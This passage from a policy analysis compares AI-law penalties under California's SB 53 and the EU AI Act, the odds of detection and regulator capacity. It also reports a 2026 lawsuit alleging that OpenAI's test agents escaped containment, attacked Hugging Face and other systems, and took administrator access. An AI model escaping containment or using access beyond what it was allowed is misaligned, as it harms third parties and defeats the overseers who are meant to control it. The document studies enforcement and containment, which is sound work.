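| $10 billion | $1 million | 53 minutes | $300 million | 11 days |
| $40 billion | $1 million | 13 minutes | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

California's fixed maximum penalty deters the largest developers least, and they are likely to have the most capable models. The state could seek several penalties at once, but if a company skipped a promised test before each of 12 releases and a court counted 12 violations, the total would still be less than three hours' revenue for the company in the bottom row.

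The European Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a formal request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model for evaluation. When it sets the amount of a fine, it must take account of commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which might worry a developer more than any fine.

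### Why the chance of detection matters as much

Suppose a promised test would delay a launch by a week. The company with $40 billion in revenue sells about $770 million in a week. Most of those sales would happen anyway, so assume the delay costs it only 1% of them, or $7.7 million.

A manager who cared only about money would compare this saving with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. The maximum fine under SB 53 is smaller than the saving, so it would not deter this manager even if detection were certain.

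| Chance of detection and a maximum fine | Expected fine under SB 53 | Expected fine under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5,000 | $6 million |
| 1% | $10,000 | $12 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $120 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1.2 billion |

If the Commission imposed the maximum fine under the AI Act, a company could expect to lose money by skipping the test once the chance of detection passed about 0.6%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the Commission usually fined companies a tenth of that, the chance would have to exceed about 6%. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine, so a regulator with a fixed maximum can still strengthen deterrence by inspecting more.

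Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found that the certainty of being caught deters crime more reliably than the severity of the punishment. Most of that research concerns individual offenders, and a company with a legal department may weigh the risks more carefully than they do. Even so, a company can easily put off a required test if nobody checks whether it was done, however large the fine.

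Detection has consequences for a company that the table leaves out. A company that skips a test may lose customers and staff when the news comes out, and people who are harmed can use the violation against it in court. Detection also helps the public, even without a fine, because someone can then insist that the test be done before the model does damage.

### How much regulators can examine

In July 2026, shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had an evaluation staff of 36 to cover every provider of a model with systemic risk on the European market. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and an official scientific panel can alert it to risks, but the office will still need enough people to decide what to ask the experts and to judge their answers.

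The enforcement workload will grow. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection that around 30 models will exceed California's compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. The EU's lower threshold covers more models. A staff of 36 could assign one person to each of 30 models, but with 200 models each person would have five or six.

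Investigating incidents also takes staff time. If two people need a week to investigate one loss of control over a model, 80 cases at a single company would occupy three or four people for a year, about a tenth of the AI Office's evaluation staff. An office of this size can examine only a few things closely. Some of its checks should be random so that developers can't predict what it will examine.

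California started with less capacity to enforce its frontier AI law, SB 53. In November 2025, Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The attorney general also enforces the state's other laws, including those on charities and water pollution. SB 53 gives him no standing power to evaluate a model.

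### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. The published date is either Monday 24 August or Saturday 29 August, depending on the source. An official letter is more likely to have gone out on the Monday, and the news may have spread on the Saturday.

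The office has also sent requests to more than 30 firms that had not published a summary of the content they used for training. This is a sensible place for a small staff to begin because anyone can check a company's website for the summary, and a firm has little room to argue about whether it exists. A good result would show companies that the office notices omissions, but it would be little evidence that the office can recognise a poor test for biological risk.

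The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, about how many incidents they had and which took place in Europe, are harder for outsiders to settle because the companies hold almost all of the evidence. If either company gives a misleading answer to a formal request, the Commission can fine it for that without first proving that its safety assessment was inadequate. A company might still contest a request about models in testing, because there is a dispute over whether the AI Act covers them.

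Because of these requests, developers now have to consider that a regulator may ask for the records behind their published claims. None of the requests is a finding that a firm broke the law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. Reuters describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

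In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the protections it builds into its public models, then tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

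Bonta alleges further attacks on software databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. He also says that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Bonta, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", which is the complaint's most quoted figure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been serious and others trivial, but outsiders can't tell without the list of cases.

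Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times reports a subpoena in September, while IBTimes UK reports one in October. Both may be right, since the complaint refers to more than one.

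OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and address the problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new scheme for disclosing misbehaviour. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so, but objected that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

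Selective enforcement would not excuse OpenAI if the allegations are true, but it could weaken deterrence. If the state sues only the company whose failure became most visible, other developers may learn to keep their failures out of view. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, so he may not stop at one company.

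Bonta's two claims are that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance. He did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, but SB 53 could still play a part because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 forbids large developers to do either where their framework or catastrophic risk is concerned. He may prefer the older laws partly because they offer broader remedies. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas the main sanction in SB 53 is a fine. Under the older laws, he would also avoid having to prove that the attack on Hugging Face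 involved a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

The Unfair Competition Law sets a small fine for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than one maximum penalty under SB 53. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements that reached the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

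The Code of Practice expects developers to test models with few or no safeguards. If a court treated removing those safeguards as a fault in itself, a cautious company might test less thoroughly. A ruling that focused on containment and monitoring would have a better effect, because the developer could still remove the model's safeguards but would have to make sure that the agents couldn't leave the laboratory and that someone would notice if they did.

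### The case for early, firm penalties

Supporters of firm enforcement can point to Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), a study of water pollution at large American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations in the same state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of this effect came from mills that had not been fined, whose managers concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

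The size of that result depends on the industry's violations already being rare and easy to measure. But the mechanism should work at least as well among frontier developers, because there are only a few of them, they watch each other closely, and their lawyers would all read the first decision to impose a fine. An early fine would also settle arguments about what the law means before vague frameworks become the accepted standard, as internal grievance procedures did in American employment law.

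Managers themselves describe a more modest effect. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 American companies about penalties against others in their industry. Only 42% could identify the severe case the researchers had in mind, but 89% remembered some enforcement against another company, and 63% said they had taken some compliance action after hearing of such a case. The researchers thought most of these companies already meant to comply, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that competitors who cheated would be punished.

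Fines for companies that break the rules can reassure those that comply, and this reassurance could matter a good deal in AI. An executive who delays a launch for a safety test may lose customers to a rival that skipped its own test. If the rival pays a large fine, the executive can more easily defend the delay to the board.

### The case against leading with threats

The opposing argument is that companies under threat protect themselves first. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that inspectors who enforce rules rigidly make companies resentful and less willing to share information. In an AI company, lawyers might review every test report before it reaches the head of safety, or tell staff to discuss doubts by telephone rather than in writing. The risk report would then get longer but contain less useful information.

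Two events of 2026 show how enforcement could discourage developers and their employees from recording safety problems. OpenAI gave Bonta's office its count of more than 80 losses of control, and the figure now appears in a lawsuit against the company. Another developer could conclude that it should not keep such a count. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack that reportedly asks who inside the company warned about safety, as the title of The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* suggests. The state may want those people as witnesses, and some might be glad to talk, but others may decide not to put their next warning in writing. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking for the warnings with the names removed, and then inviting the people who wrote them to come forward.

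Short and Toffel's finding on explicit threats only partly supports the critics, because it concerns promises that companies could have chosen not to make. Frontier developers no longer have that choice in California. The critics also have to explain why companies were quiet before anyone sued. Developers disclosed several incidents late when no state had yet fined anyone, and if Bonta's account is right, OpenAI gave his office little even when he asked formally. Fear of a fine is only one reason for silence, since companies also worry about how customers and investors will react.

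Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine the two approaches in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts with persuasion and, if a company doesn't cooperate, moves to warnings, then fines, and finally takes away its right to operate. They argued that persuasion works better when everyone knows the regulator can go further. The EU's timetable resembles this, since providers had a year under the rules before the Commission could fine them. The approach requires a regulator that knows how a company has behaved and can credibly threaten a harsher penalty. California's mildest steps differ little in severity, because even the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is trivial to a large developer.

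For frontier AI, the evidence supports firm penalties for a narrow set of violations and frequent checks on all developers. A developer that skips a promised test, invents a result or misleads a regulator has broken a rule it could easily have followed, and fining it early would not discourage anyone from looking for dangers. A developer that finds a fault in its own safeguards, reports it within days and corrects it should pay a much smaller fine, or none the first time. Companies could rely on that discount only if legislators wrote it into SB 53.

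Regulators could then watch for signs that they had misjudged the balance. If engineers stop recording objections after the first large fine, or companies suddenly mark routine test reports as confidential legal advice, the threat of fines is probably doing harm. Companies that start reporting near misses when the law doesn't require it trust the regulator to treat the information fairly.
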